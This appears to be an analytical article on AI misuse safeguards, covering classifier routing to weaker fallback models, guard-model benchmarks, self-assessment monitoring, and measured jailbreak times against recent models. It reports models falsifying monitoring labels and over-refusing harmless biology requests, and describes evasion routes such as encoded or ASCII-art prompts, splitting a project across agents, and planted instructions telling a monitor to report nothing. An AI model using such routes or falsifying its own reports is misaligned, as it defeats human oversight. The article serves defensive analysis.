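A developer could also train a fallback model that is strong in general but weak in the restricted subject. Anthropic did something similar when it limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Doing the same for cybersecurity would probably be harder, because finding flaws to exploit takes much the same skill as finding flaws to fix.

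Or the developer could refuse flagged requests rather than give a weaker answer. A refusal sets U_fallback to zero and needs no second model. The classifier could still screen requests to the strong model, so a shortage of safe fallbacks wouldn't end this kind of safeguard. But honest users would lose the whole answer whenever the classifier wrongly flagged them, and the developer would be under more pressure to raise the threshold.

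### What honest users lose as the gap grows

A large gap between the two models is good for safety when the classifier catches a harmful request. For an honest user whose request it flags by mistake, the same gap is the loss. If f is the false positive rate and V is how useful each model's answer is, the average loss per harmless request is:

f × (V_strong − V_fallback)

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of tasks, the strong model completes 90% of them and the fallback model 80%. Users then lose 1 completed task in 1,000 to routing. If a new strong model completes 98% and the fallback stays the same, they lose 1.8 in 1,000, although the classifier is no worse. If the developer refused flagged tasks instead, users would lose 9.8 in 1,000, so the fallback still prevents most of that loss. But the developer would have to reduce false positives by almost half to keep the loss from routing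 at 1 in 1,000.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects independent tests of Fable 5 from June 2026 that give some idea of these losses. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable fell back for roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another evaluator, reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% of sessions is compatible with these results, because benchmarks contain many more science questions than ordinary use does.

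The effect of flagging on Fable's scores depended on how evaluators treated the flagged questions. Vals AI published one set of results in which Opus 4.8 answered them and another that counted each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on the overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On the advanced science questions of GPQA Diamond, it lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The difference of about 38 points comes from flagged questions that Opus answered correctly. The classifiers must therefore have flagged roughly 38% to 44% of the test, and Opus got most of those questions right.

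Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers as Fable's, and Fable came first with 64.9, 3.5% above Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, Fable set a record of 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions. Because Opus answered some of the questions, the combined scores may understate what Fable could do without its classifiers. They are a better guide to what a customer would have received in Anthropic's apps.

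Long tasks showed a clearer loss. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, but only 17.6% of those in which Opus took over some or all of the work. The flagged tasks may also have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole difference. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5's 24.0%. If 35% of tasks had switched to Opus, the two rates would average 21.0%, so the evaluators probably counted some tasks differently. Claude Code, the programming tool used for this test, recorded each switch in a separate log entry, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

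All these results came before Anthropic changed its biology classifier in August and before the later Fable releases. The same science tests would probably trigger fewer fallbacks today, and flagged biology questions now go to a different fallback model, Opus 5.

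## Whether a small classifier can judge what a stronger model is asked to do

The fallback model limits harm only from requests the classifier flags. The classifier is usually much smaller than the model it guards, and the difference in ability grows with each release unless the developer improves the classifier too. If the classifier can no longer judge what people ask the stronger model to do, dangerous requests will reach that model, however weak the fallback model is.

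### What the classifier may not understand

An expert's request may not look alarming. A biologist might ask how replacing one amino acid in a protein would change how it folds, and only someone who knows that protein could say whether the answer would be dangerous. The guarded model may have that knowledge while the small classifier doesn't. In a long agent session, the only sign of a harmful purpose may be one line among hundreds of pages of code. Each step of a harmful project may also look harmless on its own.

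Context can change the meaning of even ordinary requests. The question "Can I double the amount?" is about yeast if it follows a bread recipe, but about the safe dose of a drug if it follows a doctor's prescription. A classifier that reads the earlier messages can easily tell these apart because doing so takes only everyday knowledge. In a specialised field, connecting a request to its context may take expert knowledge, and a classifier without that knowledge gains little from reading more of the conversation.

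### Why recognising a request may be easier than carrying it out

Recognising dangerous work usually takes less skill than doing it. A librarian can correctly shelve a book on rocket engines without being able to build an engine. Similarly, when a developer restricts a whole subject such as virology, the classifier has to recognise that a conversation is about virology, which gets no harder as the guarded model gets better at virology.

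A broad rule can therefore make up for a classifier's limited understanding. Understanding AI reported that Fable 5 downgraded the question "What is protein?" The classifier could flag that question by its subject, without assessing what Fable could do with proteins. But as Anthropic narrows the block, recognising the subject is less likely to be enough.

A broad rule also fails if the classifier can't tell what a request is about, which may be because it's written in a cipher or a rare language. Such a disguise helps an attacker only if the guarded model can understand it and the classifier can't, so attackers have more disguises to choose from as the gap in ability between the two models grows.

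### General models against specialised guards

Giving small guards and large general models the same requests can help show how much understanding matters. CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, did this in early 2025 for *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025). The title refers to the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

CeSIA's benchmark, BELLS, separates how harmful a request is from whether it is disguised. It has 990 direct requests, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, in 11 categories that include fraud, malware and weapons. CeSIA also made more than 5,000 disguised versions. Some change the encoding, some put the request in a story, and others come from an attacking model that refines its prompt by trial and error.

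CeSIA tested five specialised guards, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Nvidia's NeMo, against general models such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The general models got only a one-line instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign. Half of each system's score depended on not flagging direct harmless requests, a quarter on catching direct harmful ones, and a quarter on catching disguised harmful ones.

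The general models clearly did better. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Prompt Guard and LLM Guard caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories. LLM Guard did well against some elaborate jailbreaks but caught nothing when CeSIA encoded the request in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Some guards flagged everything in a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. They had apparently learned to recognize jailbreaks but not harmful requests. NeMo, which did best of the guards on direct requests, was also the only one that used a general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to make the decision.

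Some vendors designed their guards only to detect jailbreaks, which partly explains the poor results on direct requests. CeSIA also couldn't test Anthropic's classifiers, which are not available separately. Anthropic says in *Building safeguards for Claude* that it makes them by prompting or fine-tuning Claude models, so they have more in common with the systems that performed best. BELLS therefore gives good reason to build classifiers from capable general models, but it is only weak evidence that Anthropic's own classifiers fall short.

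A year later, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found more mixed results when it compared 33 systems from 17 developers. Its results suggest that a small guard can match a large model when the harm is plain. On 1,100 plainly harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, the specialised guard Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The much larger gpt-oss-120b, a general model, caught 93.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and took almost four times as long.

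General models kept their advantage on disguised requests. Specialised guards flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks, more than any other system, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Both groups did badly on ASCII art, in which typed characters form a picture of the words. The median general model caught only 10.1% of these attacks. Waibl and colleagues didn't test whether a guarded model would have understood and answered them, so it is unclear how dangerous this gap is.

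An early run also showed how a judge can do well for the wrong reason. A small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, but Waibl and colleagues suspected that it recognised the style of another Mistral model that had written some of them. When a different model paraphrased those requests, the small model's rate fell to 94%, while no other judge's score changed much. Anthropic also trains its classifiers on examples written by language models, so a classifier might similarly learn features of those models' writing that real attackers' requests don't share.

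The main limitation of both benchmarks is that they don't show whether a small model can recognise danger that only a specialist would notice. BELLS-O also leaves out borderline requests, and BELLS doesn't count them in its score.

### Whether larger models judge better

Waibl and colleagues found that newer and larger models usually don't catch more attacks, but do flag fewer harmless requests. If a lack of understanding were the main problem, these models should catch more attacks. Flagging fewer harmless requests could mean that a model is better at telling requests apart or that it is more lenient. The bell-curve model used earlier for setting thresholds can help distinguish these explanations. The last column of the table gives the separation between harmless and harmful requests that each pair of error rates implies.

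| Judge | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Implied separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% | 1.2 |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 2.2 |

The larger Ministral and the newer Sonnet tell requests apart better than the models they are paired with. GPT-5.4 doesn't, and its lower false positive rate seems to come from being more lenient. These separations are rough estimates because the error rates are averages over several sets of prompts. They are also far below the 4 assumed in the earlier example, probably because the harmless requests here look like jailbreaks too.

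If a model separates attacks from harmless requests better, a developer could use that to catch more attacks instead of flagging fewer harmless requests. Under the bell-curve model, Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 88% of attacks instead of 78% if it flagged as many harmless requests as Sonnet 4.5. A general model that answers only "harmful" or "benign" has no threshold to adjust, so the developer would have to change its instructions or train it for the task. This may explain why larger classifiers did catch more attacks at the same false positive rate in the tests by Sharma and colleagues. Waibl and colleagues instead compared models that each applied their own standard of harm.

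### Long inputs and gradual escalation

Google DeepMind tested how length affects judges of several sizes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares activation probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with three Gemini models that each read the request as a separate judge. Flash Lite is the smallest of the three and Pro is the most capable. The harmful requests all concerned cyberattacks, and the harmless ones included ordinary coding requests and security questions that resembled attacks.

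The team made the long inputs by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team also wrote conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several messages. The table gives the share of attacks each judge missed and, in the last column, the share of long harmless inputs it flagged.

| Judge | Short attacks missed | Escalating attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
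|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 27.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that takes the highest scores | 9.5% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe that averages short windows | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Flash Lite's results support the worry about small judges. It missed only slightly more short attacks than Flash, but nine times as many long ones. Pro, though more capable than Flash, missed more attacks of all three kinds. But it flagged only 6.7% of harmless short security questions, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked, compared with 14.1% for Flash. For short requests, the error rates imply a separation between attacks and harmless questions of 1.9 for Flash Lite, 2.4 for Flash and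 2.5 for Pro. Pro therefore seems to have been about as good a judge as Flash but more lenient. The team had also given Pro very little room to reason before answering.

The way the probes combine token scores explains their failures. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 1, and all other tokens score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about 0.0001 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which is too low for any usable threshold to catch. Using the highest score avoids this problem because it is 1 in both prompts. But a long harmless prompt then has many more chances to cause a false alarm. If one in a million harmless tokens scored high, about 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would contain at least one such token.

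The design Google selected averages the scores within a moving window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This makes one odd token less likely to cause an alarm, but a short harmful passage still produces a high score. Kramár and colleagues trained this probe only on shorter inputs, because training another design on long ones had cost 22 times as much.

A probe has almost no knowledge of its own, but if the guarded model's activations encode what an expert request means, the probe may be able to use that information. On a measure combining false positives and false negatives, the selected probe did better than Flash Lite and nearly as well as Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash brought the error below that of the probe or Flash alone, although the difference was within the margin of error. These results informed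 the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Google's probe still missed about a quarter of the escalating conversations. Another design missed only 5.4% of them, but flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. A window of ten tokens works when one passage reveals the attack. When a conversation turns malicious gradually, the evidence may be in how the messages fit together, which such a short window can't capture.

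### Harmful work in harmless pieces

An attacker can also spread a project over several conversations. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which attackers divided the work among multiple AI agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A more capable classifier would help little if it still judged one request at a time, because the information it needs isn't in the request.

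Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is working on a harmful project and sends ten requests, each of which a harmful user is three times as likely to send as an honest one. Any single request raises the chance that its sender is harmful to only about 3 in 100,000. If the ten requests are independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the chance rises to about 37%. Real requests are less independent, since an honest security tester also sends many related ones, but combining them can still provide much more evidence than judging each one separately.

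In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of this kind of monitoring for business customers, Abdullahi writes. The system looks for patterns across many requests and reports suspicious ones to the customer's security team. This may expose a campaign that every individual check missed, but the review happens after the model has given at least some of the answers.

What the monitor has to decide also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives some monitors a single message and others the conversation so far. Some have to judge the purpose of the tasks, and others whether the assistant's latest action is malicious. These judgments can differ, because copying a database may be routine in itself but also the final step of a theft. A routing safeguard would need to flag the copying when it is part of a theft.

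### Asking the guarded model

The guarded model itself may be the best available judge of an expert request. BELLS found that models often answer questions that they label harmful when asked to classify them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response to a prompt was inconsistent with its own label in about 30% of cases, and the figure was over 50% for Mistral Large and Grok-2. These figures also count refusals of prompts the models labelled harmless, so they overstate how often the models answered prompts they labelled harmful.

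Research on AI agents that operate phones offers similar evidence. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) argues that these models are often aware of harm, but that this has little effect while they carry out a task. All three defences it tested reduced misuse by restoring that awareness, and a separate detector offered the best balance of cost and performance. A model that fails to refuse a harmful request may therefore still identify it as harmful when asked directly.

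Anthropic has used this idea on a large share of Claude's traffic since June 2026 and calls it self-assessment. After each reply, Claude receives a hidden instruction to review the whole conversation, including its own answers. It then writes a short assessment that the user doesn't see. The assessment can give the type of harm, how urgently someone should look at it, and whether Claude refused. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that every Claude model since Fable 5 has the system.

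On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, so self-assessment may catch a different share of all harmful conversations. For example, if the expensive classifier caught 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations, self-assessment would have caught 702 of those and anywhere from none to all of the other 100, for a true detection rate between 70% and 80%.

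Self-assessment adds little compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. A separate judge as capable as the guarded model would have to read everything again, which could double the compute. According to a Bengali newspaper article, Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, each check uses only ten additional tokens and increases total compute by less than 2%, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. The 24% figure seems to refer to the 2025 design, since Anthropic's newer cascade with a probe adds only about 1%. The main benefit of self-assessment is therefore the larger model's judgement.

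This is also why self-assessment could keep pace with the guarded model. If the next Claude understands more virology, the judge does too, so Anthropic doesn't have to build a larger classifier. Claude also doesn't depend on a fixed list of harms. Prothom Alo reports that it still caught 90% of certain fraud and cyberattack examples that researchers had left out of the training data. In August, the system identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

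But better understanding doesn't guarantee better detection. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed more attacks than an older or less capable model. Anthropic's 78% and 94% are for Fable 5, and researchers would need the same measurements on several successive models to show that self-assessment improves with each one.

### Why self-assessment is not yet a gate

Self-assessment can't withhold an answer that Claude has already given. It flags conversations for later review, and Anthropic still relies on real-time safeguards to block or reroute requests. In a long session, a flag after one answer could in principle send the next request to a fallback model. That would limit how much an attacker gets, but it wouldn't protect against a single dangerous answer.

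*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a way to check a request before the model replies. The system adds a 29-token classification instruction after the user's message, and a probe reads the guarded model's activations at the end of that instruction. The system then removes the instruction from the model's working memory, so it doesn't change the answer. A developer could use the probe's score to choose which model answers. But the check uses only the request and the earlier conversation, so it lacks the evidence that Claude gets from reading its own reply.

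The 1% false positive rate would also be a problem for a gate, because each false flag would interrupt a user. A reviewer can dismiss a false flag without the user noticing. Out of 10 million harmless conversations, a gate would send about 100,000 to a weaker model. Anthropic's cascade flagged only 0.05% of traffic in its trial, although it covered fewer kinds of harm and counted exchanges instead of whole conversations.

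Self-assessment depends on the model reporting its own behaviour accurately. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented case studies of models from several developers, including some that falsified labels they produced for AI monitoring. A model that does this could hide its own role in harmful work. A separate classifier doesn't have the same reason to protect the model it monitors, though it may know less about the subject.

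A user who deceives a model may also deceive the model's own assessment of the conversation. If a user convinces Claude that a request for attack code is part of an authorised security test, Claude may write the code and then judge the conversation harmless for the same reason. Claude also reads the attacker's text when making the assessment, and that text could include instructions to report nothing suspicious. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity, especially when people deliberately try to evade it.

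The overall detection rate could be high despite this weakness. Suppose that in 100 high-priority conversations, Claude refuses 90 times and answers 10 times. If self-assessment flags all 90 refusals but only four of the answers, it catches 94% overall while missing six of the ten conversations in which Claude gave harmful help. The published 94% could have arisen this way if it includes refusals. Anthropic would need to report the detection rate for conversations in which Claude answered before anyone could judge whether self-assessment might work as a gate.

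Anthropic could also train the small classifiers on conversations that they allowed but Claude flagged, after experts had checked a sample. This would give the classifiers some of Claude's judgement without delaying every request. It wouldn't help with attacks that also deceive Claude, so examples of those would still have to come from people who attack the system on purpose.

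## How well the classifiers have held up against deliberate attack

Government testers, paid outsiders, researchers at other companies and hobbyists have all attacked the safeguards on recent AI models. By the end of 2025, testers working for the British government had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. For some systems and subjects, though, the time they needed had risen from minutes to hours.

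### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only probably harmless requests inside the safety margin, such as asking Fable 5 to look for ordinary bugs that many other models could also find. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one kind of dangerous help, such as attack code for a single type of flaw. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds, so an attacker could use the same method to get help breaking into a network and then writing ransomware.

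Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. It usually rates the narrow ones as low to moderate in severity, because each lets an attacker do only one thing.

OpenAI also worries most about universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each exchange would get worse results, and that the effort required would rise exponentially. The effort rises that fast only if a failure sends the attacker back to the start. An attacker who needs ten tries per exchange, and can repeat each exchange until it works, would need about 1,000 tries for 100 exchanges. A program could manage that, though it would be slow for a person, and a universal jailbreak would make the repeated tries unnecessary.

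### The British measurements

The best public series of attack times comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. Expert red teamers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one for the second system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, because the first had a weakness that was already public and the second required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

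Other subjects had much less protection. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team's work at the institute, Xander Davies reported 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute suggests that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend, because developers can block more of them without hurting honest users. By that reasoning, cybersecurity is harder to defend because it has many harmless uses. The model answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

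In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Two months later the institute tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the model's safeguards the company's strongest set. According to The Decoder, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives a figure of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot.

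The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

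| Date | System | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Unnamed | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Six months later | Unnamed | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| Undated talk | Unnamed | Biology | 5 hours |
| Undated talk | Unnamed | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | Success in every round, sometimes within hours |

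### How far the times can be compared

The first two rows of the table are the most comparable, because the same institute measured the same kind of attack on the same subject. But the institute doesn't name the systems, so some of the difference may be between two companies rather than between an older and a newer safeguard. The UK government's announcement of the report said that "huge strides are being made", but that protection still varies across companies. The institute's own finding was narrower, with large improvements in certain systems, mostly in biology, and much less progress elsewhere.

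Each time is also a single measurement, and luck plays a large part in any search. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break, and the experts are equally likely to succeed in any given minute. The chance that one system takes at least r times as long as the other is then:

2 / (1 + r)

For r = 42 (7 hours divided by 10 minutes), the chance is about 5%, so the two times alone are only moderate evidence of an improvement. The case for an improvement is stronger because the experts could break the first system with a method that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the second.

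Comparing across subjects is harder. GPT-5.5's six hours in cybersecurity are close to the seven hours in biology about a year earlier, but the cyber safeguards haven't necessarily caught up, because the testers had more experience by then. Davies also points out that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, so a safeguard could improve without taking longer to break. Expert hours also leave out computing time. An automated attack may need very little of an expert's time and a great deal of machine time, so a drop in expert hours could come from better tools.

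The institute also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better by comparing models' scores on GPQA, the advanced science test, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The scores explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). The competition targeted AI agents, so this probably reflects the models' own resistance more than that of separate classifiers. The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. Developers that want stronger safeguards therefore have to keep working on them even as their models become more capable.

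### OpenAI's own tests

When a classifier misses something, the model's own refusals are the remaining layer of protection. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

The improvement looks substantial, but OpenAI chose the tests. The company also says it checks that Astra withstands jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and has run new automated attacks against it. Resistance to old attacks is necessary, but real attackers will look for ones OpenAI hasn't seen. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra can also become more cautious with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker with a new account may therefore face a more permissive model than a flagged attacker would.

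Refusals in biology had moved the other way one generation earlier, between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 avoided an unsafe answer to 95.8% of the most severe biology requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol to 94.3%, which OpenAI described as a slight safety regression. Wrongful refusals of harmless biology requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. The model became much more useful to honest biologists and slightly less safe, the same tradeoff a developer makes by raising a classifier's threshold.

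In one early test of its biology safeguards as a whole, OpenAI had red teamers attempt six tasks it created to stand in for work on novel biological threats. The test was meant to prepare for models more dangerous than GPT-5.6. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. OpenAI is less concerned about a single missed prompt because it thinks an attacker would need help over many steps and would run into refusals or a ban along the way.

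### Fable 5's bounty and what "none found" means

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which outsiders reportedly spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. On 30 June, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found one.

A search that finds nothing can only put an upper limit on how easy the thing is to find. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in N hours is:

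e^(−λN)

This chance drops to 5% when λ is about 3/N, which for 1,000 hours is one universal jailbreak every 333 hours. The bounty is good evidence against any higher rate, but a lower one remains quite possible. If the true rate were one every 500 hours, the bounty would have had a 14% chance of finding nothing. At that rate, a hundred attackers who each spent ten hours would find two universal jailbreaks on average.

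The calculation assumes that every hour is equally productive, which is unlikely because attackers learn what a classifier reacts to and build on each other's partial successes. In Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration, the only complete successes came in the last two of the seven days. If the early hours of a search are mostly spent learning, 1,000 hours divided among many newcomers is a weaker test than the total suggests.

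The attackers' skill also matters. The institute's experts broke a well-defended system in about seven hours, while participants in Anthropic's bounties have spent thousands of hours on its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The systems were different, so the gap doesn't reflect skill alone. But a specialist with specialised tools can probably do in an hour what would take an average participant many hours. A bounty result shows how well a system resists people like those who took part, and well-funded criminals or state agencies may be more like the institute's experts.

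### The disputed claims of June 2026

Shortly after the launch, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information from the model on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny published several screenshots and what was supposedly Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model.

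Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers in place. Anthropic found that Fable hadn't written some of the published answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

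Parts of this reply are easy to accept. Fable 5's fallback categories don't include psychological manipulation, so an answer on that subject doesn't show whether the classifiers work. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't show this either, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them. Routing also makes false claims of success more likely, because someone who gets a helpful answer to a restricted request may believe they have bypassed Fable's safeguards when Opus wrote the answer. This could explain the answers that Fable hadn't written, although Anthropic didn't say where they came from.

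Outsiders have less reason to rely on the review of recent use. Anthropic can only find misuse that its monitoring detects, and a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers might also get past the monitoring. The company also decided for itself which answers were harmless. It may well have been right, but outsiders can't check, because publishing the most dangerous answers would have been irresponsible.

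### The suspension of Fable 5

A second claim had far greater consequences. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Tom's Hardware notes that this included Anthropic's own employees who weren't US citizens. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

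Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It tested whether weaker models could do what Fable had done. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was minor because Fable had done routine defensive work of a kind that its classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

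These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little or no uplift. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because Amazon's researchers may not have asked Fable for the most dangerous help the jailbreak could have unlocked. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to a Mythos-level model, but it doesn't describe in its post how hard it tried to get more out of Fable or how much guidance the weaker models received. Guidance matters because a model told which file to examine can find a flaw it would have missed when searching the whole program.

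Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor but still trained a new classifier to stop it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. In a very small share of cases, Fable may still give some information, which Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so ordinary programmers were interrupted more often.

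The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. According to CyberScoop's Derek B. Johnson, Anthropic and the Commerce Department agreed, after weeks of negotiation, to release the models with new guardrails and classifiers.

The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is the most favourable outside verdict on Fable's classifiers, but Anthropic relayed it without any attack times or success rates. If the old safeguards were that strong, the government cut off a widely available product because of a minor jailbreak.

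### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

The episode showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

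| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks and targets it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
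| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can't lower this level, but they might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer can't fix the weakness soon.

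By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would apparently have rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything the report described. If there had been an accepted scale, the government might have asked for a comparison with weaker models before it issued an order. But the rating would still have depended on the quality of that comparison, and the developer usually has the best access to the model and an interest in a low score.

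A jailbreak's score can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. It falls when public tools can do what the jailbreak enables, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, and rises when someone posts the method online. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher finds and keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, which would be too low if a hostile group had found the same method independently.

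The British attack times are closest to this fourth axis. They measure how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, but not how much damage it could do afterwards. When the institute compared two systems, the attack that took experts 10 minutes to find worked about as well as the one that took 7 hours. The institute adds that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Anthropic's scale is meant to capture that difference for cybersecurity, but it doesn't cover biology, where the institute saw the largest gains.

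### What a patch shows

The block rate of over 99% shows that Anthropic closed one way past the classifiers, but it doesn't measure how many others remain. Suppose 20 techniques would work against a model, and attackers are equally likely to find any of them. If a patch stops only the reported technique, 19 remain, and finding one that works takes about 5% longer on average. If the patch also stops nine related techniques, ten remain, and finding one takes twice as long. The block rate for the reported technique could be 99% in both cases.

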